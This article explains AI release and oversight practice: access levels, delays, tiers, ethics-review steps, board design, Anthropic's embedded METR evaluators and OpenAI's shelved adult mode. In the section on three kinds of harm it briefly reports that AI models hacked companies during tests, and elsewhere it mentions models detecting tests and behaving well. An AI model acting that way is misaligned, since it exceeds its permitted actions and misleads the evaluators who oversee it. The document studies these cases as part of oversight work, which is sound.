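# Ethics review before release, and delayed, paid-tier and closed releases of AI models

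## What a release decision covers

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the company use it. The developer decides who may use the model, from what date, at what price and within what limits, and whether they get a copy of it or can only send it requests. Before the release, it can also hold an ethics review, in which it asks ethicists and other outside experts whom the model could harm and on what conditions to release it.

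On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable of their generation, and general release makes a model available to any ordinary customer. Amodei said the reason was that the company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). To judge such a decision, a reader needs to know exactly what the company held back, which harms holding it back could prevent, and what else might explain the decision.

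### Weights and code

A trained model is, in practice, a file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware or alter it with further training, called fine-tuning. Source code is separate from the weights and consists of the programs that train or run the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. A model is closed if its weights stay with the developer, however many people use it, and open-weight if anyone can download them.

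The phrase "closed source" comes from ordinary software and is misleading when applied to AI models. A firm that sells a closed-source word processor withholds the human-readable code but gives customers a working copy of the program, whereas users of a closed AI model get no copy. Many open-weight models are closed-source in the literal sense, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* gives the usual distinction, in which "open source" means releasing the training code and other data as well as the weights. So when people complain that a company keeps its AI "closed source", they mostly mean that it withholds the weights.

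The weights matter more than the code because someone who has only the code still has to pay for the training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates to July 2026 of the cost of a single frontier training run, which reach hundreds of millions of dollars but are quite uncertain.

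The gap between training a model and running it is just as clear for small models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announces five small models from a research institute that published everything about them, including code and training data. Repeating the training of the largest, which has 2.7 billion weights, would take about a week on 16 machines with eight high-end processors each. The downloaded model takes up about 5.4 gigabytes of disk space, at two bytes per weight, and a decent laptop can run it. Large models need server hardware, so not everyone who can download one can run it, but renting a server for a while costs very little compared with training.

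A model's surrounding software can be released without its weights. This happened by accident in March 2026, when Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its programming assistant. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the weights did not leak, so nobody could run Claude from the published code. The leak exposed the "harness", the software around the model that instructs it how to use other tools and supplies some of its guardrails.

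Developers still have a reason to withhold their code. By the estimate above, OpenAI used nine tenths of its research computing for experiments, synthetic data and models it never released, rather than for final runs. A rival who obtained the training code and settings could presumably skip some of that work. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to do this by learning from the leaders, though their figures for three companies don't establish whether it happens.

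### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the releases of 2018 to 2022 on a six-level scale. Its examples are now dated, so the last column adds current ones.

| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's example | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Nearest case: the models Anthropic has on hold |
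| Gradual or staged | Access that widens step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 | None for long, since models pass through |
| Hosted | Use through an app or website | Midjourney | Claude Fable in Anthropic's app |
| Cloud or API | Use through other software | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Claude Fable through Anthropic's API |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data, documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | IFM's K2 Horizon |

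The "fully closed" entry is only approximate, because evaluators from outside organisations such as METR now work inside Anthropic with what Johnson's article calls "employee-like access" to its models. K2 Horizon fits the entry at the other end well. IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released it in September with its training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training), according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The hosted and API rows list the same product because large developers usually sell their models both ways. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations from a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, treats the two as a single type of release.

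Solaiman adds that a developer can open hosted, API or downloadable access to everyone, or gate it by admitting only selected users. Gating works as long as the developer can revoke a user's access, which it can't do once the user has downloaded the model. In February 2023, Meta began granting researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case. The weights leaked online a week after it started taking requests, according to *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023).

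Brammer's scale has seven levels, including a separate one for developers who publish only a paper. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* presents a later framework that replaces the single scale with separate assessments of data, code, weights and documentation, since a developer can open one and close another. This is more exact, but the step from API to download deserves most of the attention in a release decision, because no developer can reverse it.

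### Where four measures fall on the calendar

Ethics review comes first. Partnership on AI lists it as a baseline practice for the research and development stage, before pre-deployment testing, and wants the review process to cover staged rollout and when a model should not be released at all. Reviewers can freely revise their judgement until the release, but after that any change affects only what the developer still controls.

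A delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it generally. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Amodei in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The developer can end a delay at any time, but it can't recover the months of lost sales. Press reports use "delay" loosely. Johnson's article treats as one two announcements that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports separately. The first was a pause in the general release of new models, and only this one holds back models that already exist. The second was that Anthropic had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gained it six weeks.

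Free and paid tiers apply from release day for as long as the product is offered. In a freemium scheme, the basic service is free, and paying customers get more use or more capable features. Tiers are the easiest of the four measures to adjust, since the developer can move a feature between them overnight.

The decision about whether to release weights and code also takes effect on release day. A developer can open a closed model at any time, but Partnership on AI warns that once the weights are out, the original developer will in effect be unable to decommission the systems that other people build on them. Published code is no easier to recall. *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had copied the leaked Claude Code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down.

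A developer's staff can still use a model while its release is on hold, and none of these four measures necessarily prevents that. Anthropic addressed this separately by limiting internal use of one frontier model while testing continued.

### Three kinds of harm

The first kind of harm is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses the model to help do damage, for instance through fraud or a break-in. In the second kind, the system itself does something nobody asked for. The third kind is diffuse harm, which no one intends and no single conversation amounts to. For example, users could become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, relying on it for comfort until their other relationships suffer. This kind also includes a model working worse for some groups of people than for others, which is one of Solaiman's concerns.

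The second kind was rare in public discussion until the summer of 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. Google reported that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity skills. Meta's Muse broke into another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. These incidents happened in testing, so holding back general release would not have stopped them.

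Diffuse effects are difficult to assess. Solaiman points out that some impacts may not be detectable before deployment and may be difficult to trace to a particular system afterwards. Restricting access also seems a less reliable remedy for diffuse effects. Brammer's working group concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with the level of access, while the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates. These conclusions are weak evidence because they rest on interviews, a survey and expert judgement rather than counts of incidents, but they make sense, since restricting access works by keeping out people who intend harm.

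The table shows what each measure can do about each harm, based on how the measure works. "Safeguards" are the refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account bans that limit what a released model will do.

| Measure | Deliberate misuse | Unwanted actions by the system | Diffuse social effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Can make release depend on safeguards | Can demand tests, if it starts before internal use | Can raise them early, mostly by forecast |
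| Delay | Buys time to build safeguards | Helps only if the developer limits internal use or fixes the model meanwhile | Little, unless the developer uses the time to change the product |
| Free and paid tiers | Keep risky features from anonymous users; an attacker can pay | Limit how many users can give the model powerful tools | Cap free use; the heaviest users may simply pay |
| Closed weights and code | Keep safeguards in place and let the developer ban accounts | Let the developer shut the model down; do not prevent the action | Let the developer change the model later; make outside study harder |

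### Marginal risk and displacement

Even where a measure can affect a harm, the size of the effect depends on what other tools are available. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with those tools. A hardware shop that starts selling bolt cutters may add quite a few bicycle thefts if no other shop in town sells them, but hardly any if they all do. Similarly, an open-weight model adds hardly any marginal risk if it can do no more than the models people have already downloaded.

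Displacement is misuse that moves to another tool when a developer restricts one. If a restriction stops 100 attempts at fraud on one chatbot and 70 of them move to a rival, the developer sees 100 fewer attempts, but the restriction has prevented only 30.

Both ideas compare what happens with the decision to what would happen without it, so they are hard to measure, which becomes a problem at a later stage of the decision. They also change over time. A restriction that prevents a lot of harm while a model is the only one of its kind may prevent very little once other models match it.

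### Why a restriction does not reveal its reason

Solaiman notes that developers may withhold training code and settings for reasons of competition, intellectual property or misuse. The Claude Code leak shows that all of these reasons can apply to the same files. According to Nolan, rivals could use the code to improve their own products, and its details could help sophisticated attackers work around the model's safeguards. If Anthropic had not leaked the code, an outsider could not have told which concern kept it private.

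Cost is a third motive, and it applies most directly to paid tiers. Nolan describes a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the coming Mythos model larger, more capable and more expensive than its earlier ones. A company may keep such a model from free users because it fears misuse or because it doesn't want to pay for the computing, and users would see the same limit either way.

Caution can also serve a developer's commercial interest. Delays reduce sales, and Amodei calls Anthropic's delays costly. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that this sometimes has a similar effect on customers. Open releases have mixed motives too. K2 Horizon, for example, is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global AI hub. Checking a stated reason therefore requires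 stronger evidence than the restriction itself, such as a condition for lifting it that outsiders can verify.

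## Setting up an ethics review before release

An ethics review should end in a decision about one release, with written reasons that an outsider could check. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) noted that AI companies had no established best practices for managing risk, so the seven steps below are a workable order rather than an industry standard. The steps are illustrated with an invented example, in which a company's chatbot currently starts each conversation afresh and the company wants it to remember everything a user has ever told it.

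### Seven steps

The review begins with triage, in which someone decides how much scrutiny the release needs and records the decision, the reasons and their own name on a single page. Triage tends to fail because the rule that triggers a full review is too narrow. If the rule covers only new models, the memory feature won't get a full review, because the weights haven't changed. A better rule also covers new groups of users, new tools and new kinds of data.

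Even when a threshold is clear, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If the people who want to ship the product also do the triage, they will probably decide in close cases like this that the threshold hasn't been reached.

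Next, the product team should describe what the model can do, which tools and data it can reach, who will get it and what hasn't been tested yet. Teams tend to describe only the customer they have in mind. For the memory feature, that's an adult with their own phone, so the description leaves out the fifteen-year-old who lied about her age and the couple who share a tablet.

Reviewers also depend on the company for most of their facts. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or overemphasise information, deliver it late, bury the important part in a long document, or slant it unintentionally. The best protection is to use several kinds of source. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are especially useful because nobody wrote them for the reviewers.

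The list of affected people comes third, and it works well as a table with one row for each group, showing how the harm would reach them, how bad it would be and how likely it is. A list that covers only the company's customers is weak because it leaves out other people the system affects. The memory feature, for example, also affects a user's ex-husband, whose medical history the chatbot now holds without his consent. Schuett and colleagues point out that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most, many of whom belong to marginalised communities. Percentages can also mislead. If 50 million people use the feature and it seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, 5,000 people are seriously harmed.

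In the consultation, the reviewers put specific questions from that table to people who can answer them, including some of the people affected. They record each question, the material the person saw and the answer in that person's own words. Consultations usually go wrong because they happen too late or the questions are too vague. If the company has already announced the launch date, it will treat any serious objection as a nuisance. If it asks an expert whether the product is "ethical", it will get a polite yes with reservations, which doesn't help anyone decide.

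The reviewers then turn their concerns into conditions and list them in a register, each with an owner, a deadline and a test that the product could fail. Usable conditions include "the chatbot must not reveal a deleted memory in any of 1,000 attempts" and "no accounts for under-18s until an outside psychologist has seen the results of a three-month trial". "Monitor for over-reliance" isn't usable, because no result would breach it. Conditions can also restrict access. Schuett and colleagues suggest offering powerful models through an API, so that the company can check who its customers are and cut them off if necessary.

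Someone with the authority to release the product then signs a written decision that gives the verdict, the reasons, the conditions and any dissent. Such decisions commonly conclude more than their reasons support. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right, but readers couldn't have relied on the report to establish it. Dissent belongs in the document because customers can't tell what the ethicists thought from a statement that "ethicists reviewed this product".

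The last step is a check after launch, on a date set in the decision. The reviewers write a short report comparing what they expected with what happened. By then the product team has often moved on, and nobody may have recorded what things were like before launch. For example, to find out whether memory makes people more dependent on the chatbot, the company needs to know how many hours its heaviest users spent with it before the memory feature launched. The reviewers also need the right to reopen the decision, or the report will be filed and ignored.

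### What different experts can judge

Suppose the chatbot, unprompted, mentions a user's late mother on the anniversary of her death. Different experts could judge whether that's acceptable, but they would be answering different questions.

An ethicist can examine whether users meaningfully agreed to a feature, and whether the company's reasons for it would still hold if a user were fourteen or had paid nothing. Ethicists are trained to find the assumption on which an argument depends and to identify who would be harmed if it's wrong. They have no special ability to predict how many users the feature will hurt, and they can't tell from a demonstration whether a safeguard works, so they are the wrong people to certify a product as safe.

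A psychologist can explain what research has found about grief and reliance, and run a trial comparing users with and without the feature. But an eight-week trial gives little information about five years of use. It also can't settle how much dependence is too much, which is a question of values for the ethicist, the users and the company.

Security testers try to make the system do things it shouldn't, a practice known as red teaming. They can prove that a safeguard fails, for example by getting the chatbot to reveal the user's memories to a stranger. But if they try for two weeks without success, a different tester or more time might still defeat it. Red teaming also doesn't show how many strangers would try.

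Domain scientists are essential when a model has dangerous specialist knowledge, though they would have little to add about the memory feature. A virologist can judge whether an answer would bring someone closer to a working weapon or only repeats a textbook. Testers are better placed to judge whether the model would give the same answer if the question were worded differently.

Testers also need to recognise when results are misleading because a model has detected the test and is behaving well in response. Anthropic includes this skill in the expertise it requires of outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

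The outside reviewers Anthropic names are mostly testers and domain scientists. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. These are sensible choices for reviewing misuse and unwanted actions by the system. None of the work is chiefly about emotional dependence or other diffuse harms, so a company reviewing a memory feature would need different people.

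It might also have trouble finding them. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. She worries that the number of people who can evaluate these systems independently isn't growing fast enough.

### Four ways to organise the reviewers

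A developer can have its own staff do the review, set up a standing outside board, bring in experts for a single review, or have outside evaluators work in its offices. The table compares these arrangements. The SecureBio entry is only the closest example available, because its reviewers are assessing a chapter of a periodic risk report rather than a single release.

| Arrangement | What the reviewers see | What they can enforce | Main weakness | Example |
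|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Internal documents and conversations, by default | Nothing; they need good relations with management | Management can dissolve the team | DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee |
| Standing outside board | What the company shares | Whatever its contract provides | Slow to learn how the company works | Meta's Oversight Board, for content decisions |
| Experts for one job | Material on a narrow question | Usually nothing; they may need permission to publish | The company sets the question | SecureBio's review of one chapter |
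| Embedded evaluators | Most of what comparable staff see | Publication of their findings | Few people, working close to those they assess | METR at Anthropic |

Internal teams can do useful work on a release. Schuett and colleagues credit DeepMind's committee, which appears to consist of employees with other jobs, with a key role in releasing AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, had 20 members when they wrote and regularly invited engineers to join its working groups. Internal reviewers know whom to ask and can tell when a document leaves something out, but they also have careers at the company. Schuett and colleagues expect them to find it much harder to talk openly about risks when the remedy would cost the company money, and to have less protection if they do.

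Experts brought in for a single review are the cheapest to arrange and the easiest to influence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, call their review relatively lightweight and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. That's reassuring about this review, but a veto may influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it.

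A company could combine these arrangements, for example by leaving triage and follow-up to an internal team and taking the few difficult releases to outsiders. Schuett and colleagues warn that with extra layers of review, other teams may assess risks less thoroughly because they assume the board will do it. The written decision should therefore name the person who checked each risk.

### Designing a standing board

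A standing outside board takes the most work to set up. Schuett and colleagues divide the task into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources.

The board could advise the company's directors, interpret the company's ethics principles and act as a contact for whistleblowers. For release decisions, it would mainly oversee particular releases and support risk assessments. It could point out hazards missing from an assessment, try to get around a safety filter itself or commission an outside audit. If it also oversees the company's whole approach to risk, it will need members with expertise that ethicists seldom have, and much more of their time.

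The legal structure determines how much the company can pressure the board. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, is an elaborate example. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts the board's members. Because Meta pays for several years in advance, it can't easily threaten to cut the budget over one decision it dislikes. But Meta appoints the trustees, so the board isn't completely separate from it.

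Google went wrong in 2019 when it chose the members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Two of the eight were controversial. Employees petitioned for their removal, another member publicly resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council, and the company shut it down a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving the first appointments to a formation committee whose members have the time and expertise to vet candidates. After that, the board should choose its own successors, so that the company can't gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority, and no one should be removed because of how they judged a case.

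Review boards' resources vary widely. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's Oversight Board had 22 part-time members, reportedly on six-figure salaries, and an annual budget of $20 million. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an 11-member board on AI and policing that held two official meetings a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended. With full attendance, these fees would have totaled $165,000 a year, less than a hundredth of the Oversight Board's budget.

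Two meetings a year may be enough for an ethics board to advise on general policy, but not to review each release of a company that ships several models a year. The board should be able to call extra meetings itself. If only the company can call them, the board may first hear of an emergency from the press.

### Advice or a veto

The case for a veto is that a company can ignore advice when it matters most. Axon's board had no veto, and nine of its members resigned in 2022 after the company announced a product without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions are likely to be more effective and would be a more credible commitment to safety. A veto could also improve the earlier steps of a review, because a product team has more reason to answer questions properly if the reviewers can stop the launch.

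However, few companies will agree to a board with binding powers, and the law may limit how much power they can give it. Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, and it rules on posts, not product releases. If a company releases a product despite a binding decision against it, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which a rich company might accept. A board that can block a product also needs oversight, since its members may know less about the product than its makers do and lose nothing if they block it by mistake.

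As an intermediate arrangement, the company could let its directors override the reviewers, but only by the same majority with which the reviewers had voted. It could also give the reviewers the power to delay a release but not stop it, or the right to publish their advice, so that the company has to explain itself if it goes ahead. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which Schuett and colleagues cite, makes ethics reflection a precondition for research funding. A company could similarly withhold a product's launch budget until its team has completed the review.

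Voting rules can accidentally give reviewers a veto or take one away. Schuett and colleagues note that requiring a large majority biases a board towards inaction, but whether inaction blocks or permits a release depends on the default. Suppose an 11-member board needs eight votes to act. If each release needs the board's approval, four members can block a product that the other seven support. If releases go ahead unless the board objects, four members can let through a product that the other seven oppose. The charter should therefore state what happens when the board can't agree.

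The right choice probably depends on whether the company can undo the release. With hosted access, it can switch off the memory feature after release, so published advice and a firm date for the follow-up may well be enough. A power to delay, or a veto, is much easier to justify for a release of weights, because the company can't recall them if reviewers later find a problem.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

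In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. On 15 October, the company announced the first, a team of six from METR. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

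Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models stay off limits to the evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. METR already had strict rules of its own, with six levels of confidentiality described in METR (2026). At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

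Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. According to an earlier Reuters report cited by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access.

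Anthropic's scheme has three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, receives less information than they do and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic has also set four conditions for evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR is largely but not fully independent. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR, but that AI companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for research and engineering. A reviewer that needs a company's cooperation for its next project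 has some reason to stay on good terms with it. The companies also choose their own reviewers, which experts quoted by CNA consider a problem.

The embedded team does not appear to have published its own report by early December. METR published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November, but all came from other arrangements. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote one of them, did not have the new level of access. The other two, published on 5 November, drew on an assessment that began in August, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

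The main November report is still the best example of what wide access can produce. METR's researchers saw data on training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Access also helped them to discount weak evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees had reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this figure little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because a whole company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

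Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. The second reason is a real safety argument, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers.

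In that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas its agreement with the embedded team lets it redact only the narrow, predefined categories. That's a large improvement on paper, but how much it matters will depend on whether the categories include details of training and computing, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive.

The evaluation team may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. He expects the METR team to spend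 most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his worry is reasonable, and bank examiners also have a regulator's backing. The evaluators could partly address it by listing in each report what they didn't have time to examine.

The reported terms of the arrangement cover what METR may see and publish, but don't mention any power to hold back a release. METR also specialises in what AI systems can do on their own and whether they might escape control, so it could tell Anthropic much more about whether a model is likely to break out of a test than about ethical questions such as whether the model should talk to lonely teenagers.

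### Laws and agreements

Most outside review is still voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 calls for audits, but only from 2028. An audit is also narrower than an ethics review if the auditor just checks whether a company followed its own procedures, because a company can follow them and still release something it shouldn't.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, is also voluntary. *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. Anthropic's Amodei makes the weaker claim that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his company's use of embedded evaluators. *AI #197*, thezvi's newsletter of early December, mentions an OpenAI announcement that it would also allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

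Amodei now wants legislation requiring both embedded evaluators and testing. WPXI reports that under his proposal, government agencies or outside organisations they license would do the testing. Licensing could help with the problem of companies choosing their own reviewers, provided the law didn't let each company choose among the licensed organisations.

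## When the reviewers object

Most ethics reviewers can only advise, so a company can hear their objections and release the product anyway. The best-documented recent case is OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. In January 2026 a council of outside experts chosen by OpenAI objected unanimously. OpenAI told the council that it was going ahead, but by September it still hadn't launched the feature. The council's objections may have stopped the plan, but so may technical problems, doubtful investors or opposition from staff.

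### The council's powers

OpenAI began bringing the experts together during 2025. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published that September, said they would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but the company would remain accountable for its choices. OpenAI introduced the members on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They include a researcher on young people's use of social media, a former paediatrician, and professors of psychology and computing. Neither announcement mentions a power to delay a product, a right to publish advice or a route to OpenAI's directors.

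Some members had already influenced a product by then. When OpenAI was developing parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their teenager seemed to be in distress. The company credits their feedback with making the messages more caring and respectful.

Within hours of the council's introduction, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He gave December as the likely date (Fortune, 2025). After a wave of criticism, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

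There were serious arguments for the feature, which became known as "adult mode". OpenAI's principle was to "treat adult users like adults", and some employees worried that a ban on erotica rested on the same reasoning that had once kept LGBT content off limits. Rivals already allowed some erotica. Altman also suggested that explicit content would bring growth and revenue. The Wall Street Journal investigation *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, republished by Hindustan Times, reports these arguments and is also the main source for what the council said.

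### The objection in January

The council members had expressed strong reservations before the January meeting. OpenAI then told them it was going ahead anyway, and all of them were furious. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

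The Journal's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's summary says the members voted, but the Journal describes only a unanimous reaction, so there may have been no formal vote. The council hasn't published its reasoning, so it's hard to tell how much the members relied on research and how much on professional judgement. They were well qualified to judge the risk of dependence, but a panel of philosophers or ordinary users might have disagreed about how much that risk should count against an adult's freedom to choose.

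In documents seen by the Journal, OpenAI's own staff had listed similar risks, including compulsive use, emotional over-reliance, a drift towards more extreme content, and less time for relationships offline. Some of this can happen without any explicit content. Cardinell of Nomi, a companion chatbot, told Fortune that people's platonic relationships with their chatbots may turn romantic. Assessing adult mode therefore required knowing how much dependence it would add to what ChatGPT already caused, and nobody seems to have measured that.

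### How many minors would get in

The objection about minors was easier to quantify. OpenAI planned to rely on age prediction, software that uses an account's behaviour and other signals to estimate whether its owner is under 18. At one point the system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million under-18 users a week, so at that rate about 12 million of them could have opened erotic chats, though most might never have tried.

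The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) instead gives an error rate of about 10%, described as the share of users the system could misclassify. The two figures needn't conflict, since they may measure different things. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors. If the system mistakes 12 minors for adults and 88 adults for minors, it's wrong about 10% of all users and 12% of minors. The relevant figure for this decision is the share of minors mistaken for adults.

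A company can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. If OpenAI demanded stronger evidence that a user was an adult, it would let fewer teenagers through but lock out more adults. Adults were already complaining that ChatGPT treated them as teenagers after age prediction went worldwide in January, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Identity documents would be more reliable for both groups, but many people would be reluctant to provide one before an erotic chat.

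An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but neither includes the error rate the company would have accepted. The council's worry was at least reasonable, and later evidence on a related product lends it some support. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that testing in October 2026 by Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, found that the promised protections in "ChatGPT for Teens" weren't working as described. That test concerned how ChatGPT treats teenagers, though, not how many of them it mistakes for adults.

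### What stopped the launch

OpenAI had delayed the launch once before the January meeting. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that Altman declared a "code red" in December and told teams to focus on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again without giving a new date. Its spokesperson said the company was working on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical difficulties also played a part.

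On 26 March OpenAI said it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Financial Times had first reported the story the day before, and The Next Web summarises the reasons the newspaper reported.

One was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and getting them to produce it reliably was harder than the engineers expected. Models trained on data that included sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The company had met this problem in 2021, when executives found that AI Dungeon, a text game running on OpenAI's models, sometimes steered players into violent sexual themes they hadn't asked for.

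Another was commercial. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had listed them in an investor document among the main risks to its business. It was also dropping other consumer projects. Thubron notes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI gave the same reason, a change of focus, for closing its video generator Sora that week. In April, The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* still listed adult mode among the halted side projects.

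It's therefore quite possible that OpenAI would have shelved adult mode even if the council had approved it. The council's objection alone seems less likely to have led OpenAI to shelve it. OpenAI didn't drop the plan when the council objected in January, and in March it was still saying that it intended to release the feature eventually.

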